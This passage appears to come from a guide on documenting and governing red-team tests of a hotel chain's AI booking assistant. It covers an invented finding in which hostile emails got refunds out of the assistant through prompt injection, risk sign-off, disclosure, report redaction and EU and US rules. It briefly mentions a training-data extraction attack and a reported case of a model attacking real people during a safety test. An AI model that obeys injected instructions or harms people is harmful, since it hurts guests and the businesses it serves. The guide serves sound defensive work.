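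Staff approval raises a different problem, because the rule for F-1 counts only refunds that no employee approved. Once the tool holds every refund for approval, that count should be zero. Even one success would mean that a refund had bypassed the approval step, and engineers would need to find out how before the release. But the rule doesn't count hostile requests that a busy employee approves by mistake. The testers should keep the old count and add a second one for all refunds that the hotel doesn't owe. They can measure it by mixing hostile requests with genuine ones in the approval queue, with management's permission but without telling the staff which are which.

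### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk will remain after almost any fix, and a named person has to decide whether the company can accept it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and record how they made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. The hotel chain doesn't fall under the code, but it could usefully adopt all three requirements.

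An invented acceptance for F-1, after the chain has introduced staff approval, might read:

> Staff now approve every refund. In the retest of 16 to 18 November 2026, none of 60 hostile emails produced an unapproved refund, but staff wrongly approved 3 of 60 hostile requests. A dishonest guest could still get up to €200 at a time. The payment service pays no more than €1,000 a day through the assistant, and the finance department checks the refunds every week, so we could lose up to €7,000 before we notice. I accept this risk until 31 January 2027, when the refund tool will start checking whether we owe the money. Turning refunds off until then would cost us more in staff time. My acceptance ends earlier if we find more than five wrong refunds in a month, or if anyone raises the daily limit. The risk officer agrees. The lead tester notes that nobody tested the night shift.
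>
> Signed by the finance director, 20 November 2026

The person who signs needs the authority to stop the product and should be accountable for any loss. The product owner is a poor choice because a delay to the launch would count against them. Similarly, under the Commission's code, the executive who monitors a model's risks normally may not also run the research or product work that creates them.

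F-2 is harder to accept. The finance director can risk €7,000 of the chain's money, but the guests whose safety is at stake have not agreed to any risk. The chain should keep booking look-ups switched off until a retest shows a large reduction, even if this inconveniences many other guests.

Doing nothing about a risk is also a way of accepting it, but the Japanese sample doesn't name anyone who decided to leave its two low risks alone. An overdue fix needs a signature too, because the company runs the risk until the fix is made, whether or not anyone has agreed to that.

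### Findings that can't wait for the report

The testers first obtained a refund on 7 October, but the executive summary is dated 23 October. The live assistant had the same refund permissions as the staging copy. If the lead tester had waited for the report, guests could have used the weakness for another 16 days.

The Japanese guide has the red team confirm, before the attacks begin, whom to contact about an urgent finding, how to assess the damage and when to stop the exercise. A company that already has a procedure for security incidents can use it. The guide warns that a real attack may happen during the test, so the security department needs a quick way to ask the testers whether a suspicious email is theirs.

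An urgent notice can be very short, but it needs to cover what happened, whether the live system has the same weakness, and what the owner can switch off immediately. The testers should keep the attack text out of it, partly because an AI assistant may read the recipient's inbox.

Sinha and colleagues list the duties that the attackers and their host (the organisation that commissions the test) have to each other. The table adapts this list and adds the reporting duties they describe elsewhere in the paper.

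| Matter | Host | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Defines the scope, the attackers to imitate and the reports it wants | Contributes its experience, then follows the rules |
| Legal protection | Protects testers who act in good faith | Stays within the agreed limits |
| Reporting | Works with the team to develop fixes, and carries them out | Demonstrates the weakness and argues fairly for the risk it poses |
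| Publication | Sets a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Follows the policy |
| Telling others affected | Decides who is responsible, and keeps the team informed | Does it if responsible; otherwise considers asking about progress |

The last row matters because a weakness in a model may affect many companies. Sinha and colleagues describe an attack that extracted training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. If the booking assistant's testers discover a new way to hijack the underlying model, the hotel chain should tell the model's provider, which can warn other customers.

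A grace period works less well when no complete fix exists. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such cases may need longer timelines and more coordination. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the text of the working attack but publish the class of weakness early, so that other companies can limit their assistants' permissions.

### Three versions of the report

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants strict security for the report because attackers could use it. But a company that shows the report to nobody can't expect customers to rely on the test. For most companies, three versions of the report are enough.

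| Content | Full report | Customer or auditor version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Engineers, risk officer, decision-makers | Named people under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone |
| Attack text and logs | In a restricted appendix | Removed, though an auditor can inspect them on site | Removed |
| System prompt and filter settings | Exact versions, and where to find them | General description | Removed |
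| Findings | All, with the component at fault | All, with consequences, ratings and status | Fixed findings in general terms; number and severity of open ones |
| People | Names | Roles | Roles |

Some facts must stay in every version, because without them a reader would trust the product more than the evidence allows:

- the version of the application, and the dates of the test
- what the team did not test
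- the number of attempts and the rule for success, wherever the text gives a result
- the existence of any severe weakness that is still open
- who wrote this version, and who paid for the test

If even mentioning an open weakness would help attackers, the company should delay the public version until it has a fix, rather than publish one that leaves the weakness out. All versions should use the same finding numbers, so that a customer who sees F-1 and F-3 knows to ask about F-2.

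Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might disclose about a red-team exercise: which versions the testers attacked and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. They cite an example from GPT-4o, whose testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then developed defences and tests for the problem. Readers can understand this danger without learning how to cause it, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse.

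The list is a good start for a public version, but it lets the developer choose the examples and doesn't include failed attacks or unresolved weaknesses. The Commission's code is stricter about samples and requires developers to give regulators at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any records that were important for understanding a risk.

An auditor should get both a random sample of the 60 attempts behind F-1, to see what usually happens, and all nine successes. A random sample of five would include no successful attack about 43% of the time.

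Readers also need to know who wrote the report. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside evaluators of Google DeepMind's models chose their own methods, but the company's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. This division of work can be sensible, but someone who read only "independently tested" would probably assume that the testers had written the conclusions. The Commission's code lets outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the hotel chain could offer its testers the same right after a grace period.

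A published evaluation can disclose embarrassing facts that wouldn't help anyone repeat an attack. In their 2026 investigation of Claude Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues named the model and disclosed that its attack on real people happened during one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.

### Which rules ask for records of adversarial testing

As of December 2026, the clearest legal duties in the EU apply to companies that develop the most capable models. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists adversarial testing among the duties on "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from such models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual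 turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission's code is a voluntary way for these developers to comply. Signatories promise to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The report covers the test results, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and what access the testers had. Each update needs a version number and a list of changes with reasons. The code doesn't entitle a hotel chain that rents the model to a copy of the report, so the chain has to ask the provider what it will share.

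The duties of companies that build or use applications depend on what the application does. The AI Act sets testing and documentation requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the company that builds the system must meet most of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The chain's booking assistant would not normally count as high-risk. The chain must still meet the Act's transparency rules, for instance by telling guests that they are dealing with an AI system, but those rules don't require a red-team report.

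Under a newer rule for applications that produce images, since 2 December 2026 companies may not put a system on the EU market if it lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatably generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The safeguards must demonstrably work, so a red-team report would be useful evidence. The regulation allows for legitimate red teaming with such material where national law permits it, which a company should confirm with a lawyer first.

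In the United States, NIST's generative AI profile (2024) suggests red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection and is relevant to companies that develop or deploy AI. The profile is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. For a company like the hotel chain, a contract is the most likely source of a specific duty to keep red-team records, so the lead tester should read the relevant clauses before deciding which logs to delete.
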